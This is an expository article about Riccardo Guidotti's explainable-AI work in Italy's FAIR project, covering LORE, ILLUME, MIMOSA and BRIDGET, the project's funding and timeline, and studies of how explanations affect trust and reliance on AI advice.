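# Riccardo Guidotti on explainability for trustworthy AI in the Italian FAIR project

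## Guidotti's role in the FAIR partnership

Riccardo Guidotti is an Italian computer scientist who works on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. His research also covers clustering, time series and the ethics of AI. According to the University of Pisa's *Riccardo Guidotti* page, he is an associate professor in the university's computer science department. He belongs to the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), which the university runs jointly with Italy's National Research Council. He took all his degrees at Pisa, the last with a thesis on personal data analytics.

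Since 2023, some of this work has been part of Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), a publicly funded partnership of Italian universities, research institutes and companies. FAIR made Guidotti and Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, co-principal investigators of a work package on explainable AI for collaboration between people and machines. They address an increasingly common situation in which someone has to make a decision with the help of a model but cannot understand how the model arrived at its output. That person has no good way of telling when to accept the output and when to ignore it.

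### Explaining a loan refusal

Suppose a bank's loan model turns down an applicant who earns €22,000 a year and owes €7,000. If the model is a large neural network, neither the applicant nor the loan officer can trace how those figures led to the refusal. Researchers call such a model a black box. A simple model can also be a black box if its owner keeps it hidden.

The bank could replace it with an interpretable-by-design model, one whose decision process a person can read. The usual example is a small decision tree. It might approve any applicant who earns more than €25,000, approve any other applicant whose debts are below €5,000, and refuse the rest. The officer can follow the branches to the decision and needs no further explanation, because the branches are the model's whole decision process.

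The bank could instead keep its black box, with whatever accuracy it had, and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Some of these methods train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box and that people read in its place. But the explanation is a reconstruction, so it can be wrong about the model. Giannotti, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) named both routes as aims of their group in *Trustworthy AI at KDD Lab*, and wrote that researchers must pursue them with the trade-off between performance and interpretability in mind.

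Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, or for decisions on very similar cases. It might say that the model refused an applicant because their income was below €25,000 and their debts were above €5,000. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs, for instance that debts matter only for people on low incomes. The applicant will mostly care about the local explanation, while a regulator reviewing all the bank's lending needs something closer to the global one. The KDD Lab has a method that merges many local rules into a single global explanation.

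The rule about income and debts is a factual explanation because it gives the conditions that held in this case and produced the refusal. A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €4,000. Counterfactuals appeal to people affected by a decision because they can suggest what to do next, but many are useless for this because they involve changes a person can't make, such as being ten years younger.

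### The partnership and its argument about trust

Italy funded FAIR (*Future Artificial Intelligence Research*) through its National Recovery and Resilience Plan, the programme for spending its share of the European Union's NextGenerationEU funds. The Ministry of University and Research (MUR) published a summary of the winning proposal that lists a total cost of about €122 million and a ministry grant of about €114.5 million. The budget includes €45.4 million for "cascade calls", competitions through which the partnership brings in outside participants such as start-ups and smaller companies.

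A non-profit foundation, the "hub", is responsible for the project, while groups of institutions called "spokes" carry out the research, each on one theme. KDD Lab's *Future Artificial Intelligence Research* page lists four national research institutions, fourteen universities and seven companies among the partners. The ten spokes have themes such as resilient AI, adaptive AI and green-aware AI. Seven "transversal projects" allow several spokes to work on a shared question, such as the legal and ethical design of trustworthy systems.

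FAIR based its proposal on the argument that organisations had so far adopted AI mostly where little was at stake, while uptake in healthcare, public administration and safety-critical industry lagged behind expectations. According to FAIR, people saw AI as a threat to their autonomy and capacity for oversight, the systems took effort to use, and the interfaces were unsatisfying. Above all, people distrusted the systems because they knew too little about the systems' assumptions, limitations and capabilities.

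Guidotti's work package depends mostly on that last step. Explanations are a plausible remedy if people distrust AI systems because they don't know how the systems work and where they fail. They will not cure distrust that comes from experience of systems failing, though better systems might. The summary contains no adoption figures or user studies that would show which cause is responsible. Knowing more about a system also won't necessarily make people trust it more, and an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. For example, a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the model judges self-employed applicants badly should trust it less on those applicants.

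### Work package 1.1

The University of Pisa leads Spoke 1, "Human-centered AI", with the Scuola Normale Superiore and the National Research Council as affiliates. Dino Pedreschi, a Pisa computer scientist and a colleague of Guidotti's in the KDD Lab, coordinates it. Slides from FAIR's kick-off meeting on 10 March 2023 set out the spoke's plans, and the organisers of a doctoral programme reused them that November in the University of Pisa's *Italian National PhD in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The spoke took on three research questions: how people and AI systems can work together on complex decisions, how to understand and govern the effects on society of large systems made up of both, and how to design trustworthy AI responsibly. It divided the research into seven work packages.

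Giannotti and Guidotti lead the first of these, work package 1.1, for which the Scuola Normale is the responsible institution. The package's full title is "Explainable AI for synergistic Human-AI collaboration", and it has three aims.

One is conversational explainable AI. In the loan case, the officer could ask a follow-up question, such as whether a guarantor would have made a difference, and get an answer about the same decision instead of a fixed printout.

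Another is to engage users with factual, counterfactual and other "high-level" explanations, meaning explanations in terms that people already use, like income and debt, rather than a network's internal numbers. Giannotti and colleagues acknowledged in the project's first year that the field still needed a formalism for explanations, and standards and metrics for how comprehensible an explanation is to people. They added that such standards would have to draw on cognitive science and human-computer interaction research.

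The third and most ambitious aim goes beyond explanation in the usual sense. The University of Pisa slides describe machine-learning models that "know what they don't know", meaning they detect when their own output is unreliable and can identify when and why to hand a decision over to a person. The bank's model would decide the clear applications and pass the doubtful ones to the officer. According to the slides, these models should also suit both "system 1" and "system 2", psychologists' labels for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. For example, an officer with thirty seconds per file needs different things from the model than an officer preparing an appeal.

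FAIR asked Giannotti and Guidotti for methods of explanation and deferral, but did not make them responsible for auditing deployed systems or for showing in the field that the methods improve decisions. Work package 1.6, led by the philosopher Adriano Fabris and the computer scientist Anna Monreale, covers tools for auditing AI systems and checking them against ethical values and legal norms. Work package 1.7 covers pilots in real settings, including healthcare, recruitment, finance and justice.

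A year into the project, Spoke 1 held a workshop in Pisa on 19 and 20 February 2024. Giannotti and Guidotti had the first research session in the programme, right after Pedreschi's welcome, under the title of their work package (FAIR, 2024). According to the published titles, one talk presented a platform for exploring local explanation methods, named LORE after a rule-based explainer that Guidotti developed with colleagues. Another dealt with hybrid decision-making, in which a person and a model share decisions. Others covered diagnosing oral cancer with deep learning and comparison to earlier cases, and keeping a human in the loop when people interact with a robot called ABEL. No title mentions conversational explanation, but the talks may still have covered it.

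### BigBox and FairXAI

The clearest example of this research extending beyond the university is "From Black Box to Glass Box" (BigBox), a cascade-call project. The software company Kode ran it with the KDD Lab, using FAIR funding from Spoke 1. Andrea Spinelli and Chiara Baraglia of Kode presented the project on 11 December 2025 at FAIR's closing conference in Rome.

The product is FairXAI, a software framework for explaining models that other people have built. According to Kode's *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), it produces counterfactual explanations as logical rules, mainly by optimising existing methods, "particularly LORE and its derivatives". It handles tables, images and time series, and a guided interface is meant to let people without machine learning training use it. Kode presents FairXAI as a tool for explanation and, despite the name, does not mention any test of whether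 a model treats groups fairly.

Kode expects its BigBox software to foster trust and adoption in healthcare, finance and industrial maintenance, but the announcement includes no user trial and no measurement of how accurate the explanations are. BigBox does at least show that a firm outside the university judged the Pisa group's methods worth turning into a general tool when public money helped pay for it.

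The spoke's work on explanation also had outlets other than BigBox. Fondazione FAIR's preliminary programme, *FAIR General Conference 2025* (2025), includes a session on explainable AI, chaired by Pedreschi, in which Salvatore Rinzivillo of the National Research Council was to present "XAI platform: the FAIR way to eXplainable AI". The programme does not list Guidotti as a speaker.

### Who paid for what, and until when

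Guidotti and colleagues set out LORE, their method for factual and counterfactual rules, in papers published in 2019 and 2022. FAIR began in January 2023, so it cannot have paid for those papers and should not get credit for them, although it later paid Kode to build on LORE.

The KDD Lab has many funders. Giannotti and colleagues listed eleven projects, with FAIR as a separate entry from "XAI", a European Research Council grant for research on explaining AI decisions. Their overview acknowledges money from FAIR and from two projects on infrastructure for social data mining. This shows that FAIR supported the paper, but not that it financed each of the methods the paper describes, most of which are older. MIMOSA, Guidotti's project on interpretable-by-design models, is also separate from FAIR. The Italian Science Fund finances it from 2024 to 2029.

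FAIR's partners give different end dates for the project. The KDD Lab gives 31 December 2025, after 36 months, while the University of Catania's *FAIR* page gives 30 April 2026, after 40 months. The earlier date is the planned end, and the later one includes an extension. The original call capped projects at 36 months, with some room for extension. In November 2025, the ministry's (MUR) *Decreto Direttoriale n. 1745 del 19 11 2025* (2025) allowed projects under that call to continue until 30 April 2026 if they needed to.

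MUR's *Decreto Direttoriale n. 475 del 23 04 2026* (2026) granted one more postponement. The hubs had to deliver their final reports by 29 May 2026, but the projects could keep spending until 30 June on activities and results in those reports. Because the decree applies to every partnership under the call, recovery-plan funding for the work package ended by the middle of 2026 at the latest, though FAIR itself may have ended earlier.

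The foundation continues beyond the grant. Its purpose, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR* page, covers recovery-plan projects "and any subsequent funding". *AI for the future of Italy* (2025), an account of the closing conference by Fondazione Bruno Kessler, one of the partners, describes it as continuing as a national infrastructure. Its research budget is less certain. MUR (2026) has set aside €300 million for research after the recovery plan and will distribute it according to performance. Alfonso Fuggetta (2026), in *Le strutture nate con il PNRR cercano una exit strategy*, pointed out that this sum covers 2027 and 2028 and must fund nineteen centres and partnerships, plus some health initiatives. An even split among the nineteen would give each less than €8 million a year, compared with the roughly €34 million a year that FAIR's grant provided over 40 months.

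Fuggetta, a former director of the Politecnico di Milano's digital innovation centre, also observed that hub foundations have no stable research staff and that members' yearly fees cover administration, not research. FAIR has collected such fees. *Delibera 120* (2025), from the board of Sapienza University of Rome, concerns a €20,000 contribution to the foundation's management fund for 2024. Fees of that size can keep an office open, but they cannot replace the grant that paid for Giannotti and Guidotti's work package. MIMOSA, which has three years left to run, is a more secure source of funding for Guidotti's own research.

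## How local explanations are made, and where they mislead

LORE (local rule-based explanations), the method Kode built on for FairXAI, explains a black box's decisions one at a time. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed it for tabular data and for decisions with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. LORE works by querying the black box many times and needs no access to its internals.

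The method assumes that a small decision tree can imitate the black box close to any one applicant. The boundary between granted and refused applications may be too complicated to describe for all applicants at once, but it is probably much simpler near a single applicant.

### From one refusal to a set of rules

LORE first generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one. It starts with copies of the real applicant and changes them with a genetic algorithm, which swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random, and keeps the results that score best on a "fitness" formula. For an artificial applicant z near the real applicant x, the formula is:

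fitness(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here b is the black box's decision, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An artificial applicant at distance 0.1 who gets the same decision scores 1.9, while an exact copy scores 1. LORE then runs the algorithm again, rewarding the opposite decision. Half of the resulting neighbourhood therefore lies on each side of the boundary. This matters because a tree trained only on cases with the same decision can't learn where the decision changes. Guidotti and colleagues chose 1,000 artificial applicants and ten rounds of the algorithm.

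The black box then labels every artificial applicant, and LORE trains a decision tree on the labels and draws the explanation from the tree. In one of the paper's examples, the black box refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the factual rule: refuse if the applicant is 25 or younger, works as a clerk and earns 900 or less.

To find counterfactuals, LORE collects the paths that end in approval and counts the conditions on each path that the clerk fails to meet. The example tree has four such paths. Two need a single change, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job. The other two need the clerk to be over 25 and to change something else, so LORE discards them. Counting changes is a crude measure of effort, since finding a new occupation counts the same as earning slightly more. The counterfactuals also describe the tree rather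 than the black box, which might still refuse the clerk after a raise.

Guidotti and colleagues compared these local trees with a single global tree for all cases. On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, the local trees scored 0.988 for agreement with the black box, and the global tree scored 0.571. On criminal-risk data from the American COMPAS system, the scores were closer, at 0.992 and 0.935, but the local trees averaged under five levels deep, while the global tree had twelve levels.

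The local scores overstate how well each tree imitates the black box, because the researchers computed them on the same artificial cases they used to train the tree. A better measure is how often the tree agreed with the black box about the real person. On the German data they agreed 92.5% of the time, so for about one borrower in thirteen LORE produced a rule for the wrong decision. Anyone can easily detect this error by comparing the rule's outcome with the bank's decision.

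Instability is harder to notice. The genetic algorithm involves chance, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different neighbourhoods, trees and reasons. In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (2022), Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues addressed this by generating several neighbourhoods, training a tree on each and merging the trees. They also aimed for counterfactuals that people could act on. This version's software library, described on PyPI's *LORE sa* page, lets users replace the genetic algorithm with random sampling. Random sampling may be simpler, but in the 2018 experiments the genetic algorithm did better than the alternatives, which included adding random cases.

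### High fidelity with the wrong reasons

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the black box. For a tree c, a black box b and N cases z₁ to z_N, it is:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ I[c(zᵢ) = b(zᵢ)]

If a tree agrees with the black box on 950 of 1,000 nearby cases, its fidelity is 0.95. The LORE experiments used a related score, F1, which balances two kinds of error.

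Suppose the bank's black box refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores income. Suppose also that 950 of the 1,000 nearby cases have either both a low income and one of those postcodes, or neither. A tree that uses only income will have a fidelity of 0.95, and the applicant will hear that they earn too little. The explanation has high fidelity but poor faithfulness, meaning it does not reflect what drove the decision. LORE replaces values feature by feature, which should break up some of these coincidences, but the fidelity score does not show whether any remain.

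To measure an explanation's faithfulness directly, researchers need to know how the black box reached its decision, and normally they don't. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021), Guidotti avoided this problem by generating artificial classifiers with known logic, treating them as black boxes, and comparing each explanation with the true one. In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues reused this test, called SENECA, to evaluate their new method, ILLUME.

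Piaggesi and colleagues compared ILLUME with LIME and SHAP, the two most familiar explainers of this kind. LIME fits a linear model to random cases near the one in question, and SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide credit for an output among the features. Each method gives every feature an importance score. The researchers measured how closely the direction of those scores matched that of the true scores, with 1 for a perfect match. They explained 2,048 cases for each classifier.

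| Relevant + irrelevant features | ILLUME | Single global linear model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.588 | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.476 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.181 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

ILLUME did best on small problems, but every method did badly once there were 16 features, and a real loan application can easily have more. With 64 features, ILLUME did no better than a single linear model applied to everyone.

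In the same experiment, fidelity was a poor guide to whether the explanations were correct. ILLUME's surrogate correctly predicted the classifier's output in 79.9% of cases with eight features and 78.6% with sixteen, but the match with the true reasons fell from 0.476 to 0.181.

Tests on artificial classifiers have their own bias towards explainers that share the classifiers' form. In the part of the test that used rule-based classifiers, an ordinary global decision tree came first, as Piaggesi and colleagues expected, because the classifiers were themselves decision trees. But the poor results for LIME and SHAP fit with outside work. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) also found many defects in both.

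### When tests of faithfulness disagree

The logic of a real black box is unknown, so researchers test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied three such tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. "Sufficiency" keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks whether the model's output still supports the original decision. "Comprehensiveness" deletes those features and checks whether that support falls. "Infidelity" changes the input in many small ways and measures how badly the explanation's importance scores predict the resulting changes in the model's output.

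Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a loan model refuses anyone with a low income and high debts, and also anyone with a new job who wants a large loan. An applicant meets all four conditions, and the model treats a deleted feature as an unmet condition.

One explanation lists income and debts. If the bank keeps only those two facts, the model still refuses the loan, so the explanation passes on sufficiency. If the bank deletes them, the model still refuses on the other ground, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness. A second explanation lists income and the new job. Those facts alone don't justify a refusal, so it fails on sufficiency. Deleting them leaves neither ground complete, so the model approves the loan and the explanation gets a perfect score for comprehensiveness. Most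 people would prefer the first explanation because it describes a complete reason, but an applicant who wants to know what has to change might learn more from the second.

The proof shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how often they do. It covers importance scores and lists of features rather than the rules LORE produces, although a rule does pick out a list of features. Other researchers had concluded from similar disagreements that some faithfulness measures were too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues drew a milder conclusion, which seems right for the loan example. They argued that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results.

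The setting in which an explanation is used can settle some of these questions. American lenders must give rejected applicants notices stating the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing those reasons. The purpose and format of the notices justified some of the choices made in the procedure but left others open. An auditor who receives a faithfulness score therefore needs to ask which test produced it and why that test suits the case.

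### Why local and global explanations differ

Even a completely faithful explanation can mislead someone who applies it at the wrong scale. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models explOiting*, which sets out the MIMOSA framework. They trained a generalised additive model to diagnose Covid-19 from lung capacity and carbon monoxide in the breath. This type of model passes each feature through its own curve, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up, so a person can inspect every part of it.

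Lung capacity had a positive weight in the model as a whole, but its contribution was negative for one patient who did not have Covid and whose lung capacity was close to average. Both figures are correct because the weight is the same for everybody, while the contribution also depends on where the patient falls on the model's curve for lung capacity, which can dip below zero in one range and rise steeply in another. A doctor who knew only the global weight would therefore get the direction wrong for this patient, and a regulator would misjudge the model by generalising from this one case. The data are synthetic, so the example doesn't show how Covid affects the lungs.

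Guidotti's group has tried to connect local and global explanations, working from both directions. In *GLocalX*, Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2021) merged local rules step by step into a global set. They reported that the global set could often be both accurate and comprehensible, even for data with many features.

ILLUME goes the other way and derives local explanations from a global surrogate. A neural network first produces a separate table of weights for each applicant. ILLUME uses the weights to combine the applicant's original features into a smaller set of new ones, and then trains one simple model on the new features of all applicants to imitate the black box. Because each combination is only a weighted sum, ILLUME can translate the simple model back into the original features. If βᵣ is the simple model's weight for new feature r, and Wⱼᵣ is the applicant's own weight linking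 original feature j to it, the importance of feature j is:

ψⱼ = Σ βᵣ × Wⱼᵣ

Piaggesi and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, a 25-year-old who was refused a loan. The importance scores for her refusal are 0.8 for income, 0.5 for education and −0.2 for age. Suppose the simple model gives two new features weights of 2 and 1. Income enters only the first feature, where Alice's weight for it is 0.4, so its importance is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Education enters only the second, with a weight of 0.5, so its importance is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Age enters both, with weights of −0.2 and 0.2, so its importance is 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.2. Another applicant would have different personal weights, but the simple model's weights would still be 2 and 1.

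During training, ILLUME pushes similar applicants towards similar weights to keep their explanations consistent. Piaggesi and colleagues tested the effect on 18 real datasets, reporting each method at its best settings. For robustness, or how little an explanation changes between similar cases, LIME scored 0.978, ILLUME 0.959 and SHAP 0.373. SHAP came first for faithfulness, followed by ILLUME at 0.656, while LIME scored 0.230. Of the three, only ILLUME did well on both measures, and it was statistically tied with the leader on each.

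A version of ILLUME that produces rules also scored higher than LORE on robustness (0.505 to 0.225) and faithfulness (0.658 to 0.500). The paper cites the 2022 version of LORE, which was meant to be stable. Guidotti is an author of both ILLUME and the earlier LORE.

ILLUME is also fast once trained. It explained a case with 16 features in under five milliseconds, whereas with 32 features, LIME took about 27 seconds and SHAP about 22.

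The faithfulness scores deserve some caution because Piaggesi and colleagues counted an explainer as faithful if it gave similar explanations for cases with similar black-box outputs. A model can reject two applicants with equal confidence for different reasons, and an explainer that correctly showed the difference would score lower.

ILLUME also handles surrogate errors in a questionable way. When the surrogate disagrees with the black box about an applicant, ILLUME finds the nearest applicant who got the same decision and whom the surrogate classified correctly, and uses that person's explanation. This ensures that the explanation matches the black box's decision, but the applicant receives reasons worked out for someone else.

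The method also gives a regulator little global explanation. The simple model's first feature might combine age and income for Alice and something else for the next applicant, and each applicant's weights come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

FAIR helped fund ILLUME, along with the European Research Council's XAI grant, a data-infrastructure project and MIMOSA. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) presented a related method, GROUX, in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation* at a conference in Bologna that October. Its public abstract and conference listing name no funder, so there is no good basis for crediting it to FAIR. GROUX is meant to explain at a level between local and global. It divides the data into groups and trains a readable model for each, which might give the bank one set of importance scores for salaried applicants and another for the self-employed.

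### Replacing the black box

With MIMOSA, Guidotti tries to avoid the problem of faithfulness altogether. In the framework paper, he and his colleagues define a learning algorithm that takes data, the correct answers and a family of opaque models, and returns a readable model, with the aim "to ultimately replace existing uninterpretable models with interpretable counterparts". LORE uses a genetic algorithm to explain a decision, but the black box still makes it. MIMOSA would use evolutionary algorithms or deep learning to find a good tree, rule set or other readable model, and the bank would use that model to make its decisions.

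A tree that agrees with the black box on 95% of applications misdescribes the other 5% when it serves as an explanation. If the bank replaces the black box with the tree, those 5% of decisions change, but the tree explains every decision the bank makes. The important question is then whether the changed decisions are worse.

Guidotti and colleagues expect readable models to earn more trust, and they want MIMOSA's models to meet tests of fairness, privacy and causal reasoning too. The paper provides definitions for this programme but doesn't test whether it works. Some results are encouraging. Classic algorithms build a decision tree greedily, choosing the split that looks best at each step, but newer ones that search more thoroughly find more accurate trees. The GLocalX results also suggest that accuracy and readability conflict less than people often assume.

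Still, according to the paper, today's readable models usually lose some accuracy, particularly when there are many features or the relationships between them are highly non-linear. A bank would have to weigh that loss against the value of knowing the reasons for its decisions, and in medical diagnosis the loss could be much harder to accept.

Readable models can also be unstable. Guidotti and colleagues say this is typical of rule-based models, and that importance scores can be unstable when features are correlated, as income and debt often are. A bank that retrained its decision tree on slightly newer data might get different reasons for much the same decisions. Each set of reasons would accurately describe how the tree decided, but applicants could fairly wonder how much weight to put on them. Models that decide by comparing new cases with past ones have other weaknesses, including sensitivity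 to noisy data and similarity measures that are hard to understand when there are many features.

Finally, even a type of model that people can read may be too large to read in practice. Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to one rule, so a tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight rules. A tree with twelve levels, the depth of the global trees in two of the 2018 LORE experiments, can have 4,096. An applicant would need to follow only one path of at most twelve conditions, but a regulator who wanted to know how the bank lends would have to understand all the rules.

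## What explanations offer for trust and shared decisions

In an early case for explanations, *The AI black box explanation problem*, Guidotti, Monreale and Pedreschi (2019) wrote that it would be "impossible to gain the trust of people" if opaque tools made crucial decisions and nobody explained the reasoning behind those decisions. On this view, trust requires an explanation, though an explanation may not be enough to produce it.

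Guidotti later made the milder prediction that people would trust and accept an AI system more easily if it used an inherently interpretable model, partly because they could check the model's ethical properties. He made it in the grant abstract for MIMOSA, which appears in the University of Pisa's *Abstract dei progetti FIS*.

By October 2025, trust was one of several arguments Guidotti and colleagues made for interpretability. In their paper on the MIMOSA framework, they give seven reasons for it: trust and transparency, accountability, compliance with regulations, debugging, fairness, collaboration between people and AI, and ethical decision-making. They add that trustworthiness also depends on high accuracy and few errors. On collaboration, they argue that people can validate, adjust or override the decisions of a model they can read, and that this leads to better outcomes.

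Explanations might raise people's trust in a model, match that trust more closely to the model's reliability, or improve the decisions that people and models make together. Guidotti's texts claim that explanations raise trust, and the 2025 paper also claims that they improve decisions. None of the texts states outright that trust should follow reliability, although the argument about overriding depends on it. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation after reading the explanations trusts the model more, and may make better decisions if the model is good, but is no better at catching its mistakes.

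### Trust in a wrong diagnosis

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a weak positive correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Squaring that figure suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Other factors can matter more, as in a Vienna project they describe that showed residents their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations did little to sway residents, who trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a company.

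Medical studies have been more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a three-phase study with dermatologists, reached the conclusion in its title. Guidotti has worked on a test, partly funded by FAIR, that used ABELE, an explainer that generates artificial images of skin lesions. The black box classifies some of these images the same way as the patient's lesion and others differently. In an online survey, 156 people rated their confidence in the black box's diagnoses from 0 to 100 before and after seeing such images. Average confidence rose from 67.7 to 77.1.

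The researchers had planted one wrong diagnosis among the ten, along with misleading images to support it. That case produced the largest rise, about 22 points from a starting level of 53.1. Medical experts' confidence in it rose from 39.2 to 61.8. A single case can't establish a general pattern, and a low starting point leaves more room to rise. Still, the experts had been right to doubt the diagnosis, and the explanation led many of them to drop that doubt.

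The survey also asked participants to classify lesions using the explanations, and they got 82% right. Everyone had an explanation, however, so this result doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Metta, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2024), in *Advancing dermatological diagnostics*, also present higher trust and confidence among experts, novices and laypeople as a success, but for a patient it is a success only if the diagnosis is right.

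### Telling good advice from bad

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a more demanding standard, appropriate reliance, which means that people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. An AI model gave advice on every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

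Half the participants received short written explanations with the advice. The experiment also varied a second kind of transparency. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict, but only half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
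| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, because people agreed with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right. People did not get better at spotting the AI's errors, and the small drop in how often they overrode it could easily be due to chance.

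Showing the separate verdicts did increase over-reliance. Participants overrode wrong advice less often, and this time the drop was statistically significant. They treated agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement did not indicate this. If the rates in the table held for a weaker model, showing separate verdicts would do harm if the model was right in fewer than about 55% of cases.

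The experiment is also evidence against Guidotti, Monreale and Pedreschi's 2019 claim that people won't trust opaque tools. Participants who saw no explanation still accepted 60% of the wrong advice. But relying on advice about a car is different from trusting a tool with a crucial decision, so the claim could still be right about medicine or the courts.

In joint decisions, even the participants who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, though they would have scored 75% by accepting everything. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Another meta-analysis they cite found that AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement.

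One exception is work by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping. In that work, explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The reflection may have made the difference, since it gives people a reason to question the advice. The car explanations, by contrast, were arguments for the AI's own verdict. LORE's counterfactuals show people what would have changed the decision, but it would take another experiment to find out whether that helps them catch errors.

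### Explanations for different people

Guidotti also co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024), a manifesto of 28 open problems that takes a more cautious position. It states that explainability alone is widely acknowledged to be insufficient for trustworthiness, and that its connection to the other requirements remains unclear. It also repeats an earlier finding that too few empirical studies test whether explanations work.

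The manifesto supports fitting explanations to their audience, whether developers, designers, regulators or ordinary users. In one of its examples, a model classifies a 20-year-old as a "young adult". An explainer highlights the person's teeth, but the viewer can't tell whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile. A developer could test altered photographs to investigate, but most users would have to guess. Audiences also differed in the skin-lesion survey, where confidence rose after the explanations in every age group except the over-55s, whose confidence started low and fell further.

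Deciding how much an explanation should leave out is harder. Longo and colleagues discuss a proposal to accept "satisficing" explanations in most cases, which are good enough for their purpose without being complete. Such an explanation may suit a loan applicant who wants to know what to do next, but it is riskier for an officer deciding whether to overrule the model, because the missing part could reveal a mistake.

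### Who decides, and when control passes

Since explanations don't reliably help people catch errors, it matters which cases a person decides. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026), a survey by several of Guidotti's colleagues, including Giannotti, distinguishes three arrangements. In human oversight, a dermatologist accepts or rejects each of the model's diagnoses. In learning to abstain, a routing rule sends each image either to the model or to the dermatologist. In learning together, the dermatologist sees the model's reasoning and can correct it.

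A routing rule should minimise the total cost of mistakes. In simplified notation, the cost for a case x is:

cost(x) = I[r(x) = 0] × M(x) + I[r(x) = 1] × H(x)

Here r(x) is 0 if the model decides, with loss M, and 1 if the person decides, with loss H. H can include the cost of the person's time. A case should therefore not go to the person just because it is hard for the model. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a loan application wrong and the loan officer has a 45% chance, the model should decide.

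*Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti, 2024) presents BRIDGET, a system partly funded by FAIR that combines learning to abstain with learning together. It is designed to switch between a phase where the person is in command and one where the machine is. This comes close to the aim of work package 1.1, a model that can identify when to hand over a decision.

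In a bank, the loan officer would start in command. The officer decides each application, and the model separately makes its own prediction. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, BRIDGET calculates how sceptical to be of the officer:

scepticism = p(model's answer) × model's record − p(officer's answer) × officer's record

Each p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Each record reflects how often the model's or the officer's answers of that kind have become the final decision, with recent cases counting for more. Suppose the officer wants to approve a loan but the model puts the probability of refusal at 0.8 and approval at 0.2. If the model's record on refusals is 0.9 and the officer's record on approvals is 0.95, the scepticism is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.53.

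If this exceeds a chosen threshold, BRIDGET suggests a refusal. The officer can ask for an explanation, such as similar cases, a local rule or an overview of the model's logic, and then changes or keeps the original answer. The officer always makes the final decision, and the model learns from the result. The officer can also correct the model when it gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

The model takes over only when it has processed enough cases, its average record is high enough and the officer agrees. It then decides most applications. For each one, BRIDGET multiplies the model's probability for its answer by the model's record to get a score called "belief". If belief falls below a second threshold, the officer decides, and BRIDGET can explain the model's uncertainty by showing other cases on which it was similarly uncertain.

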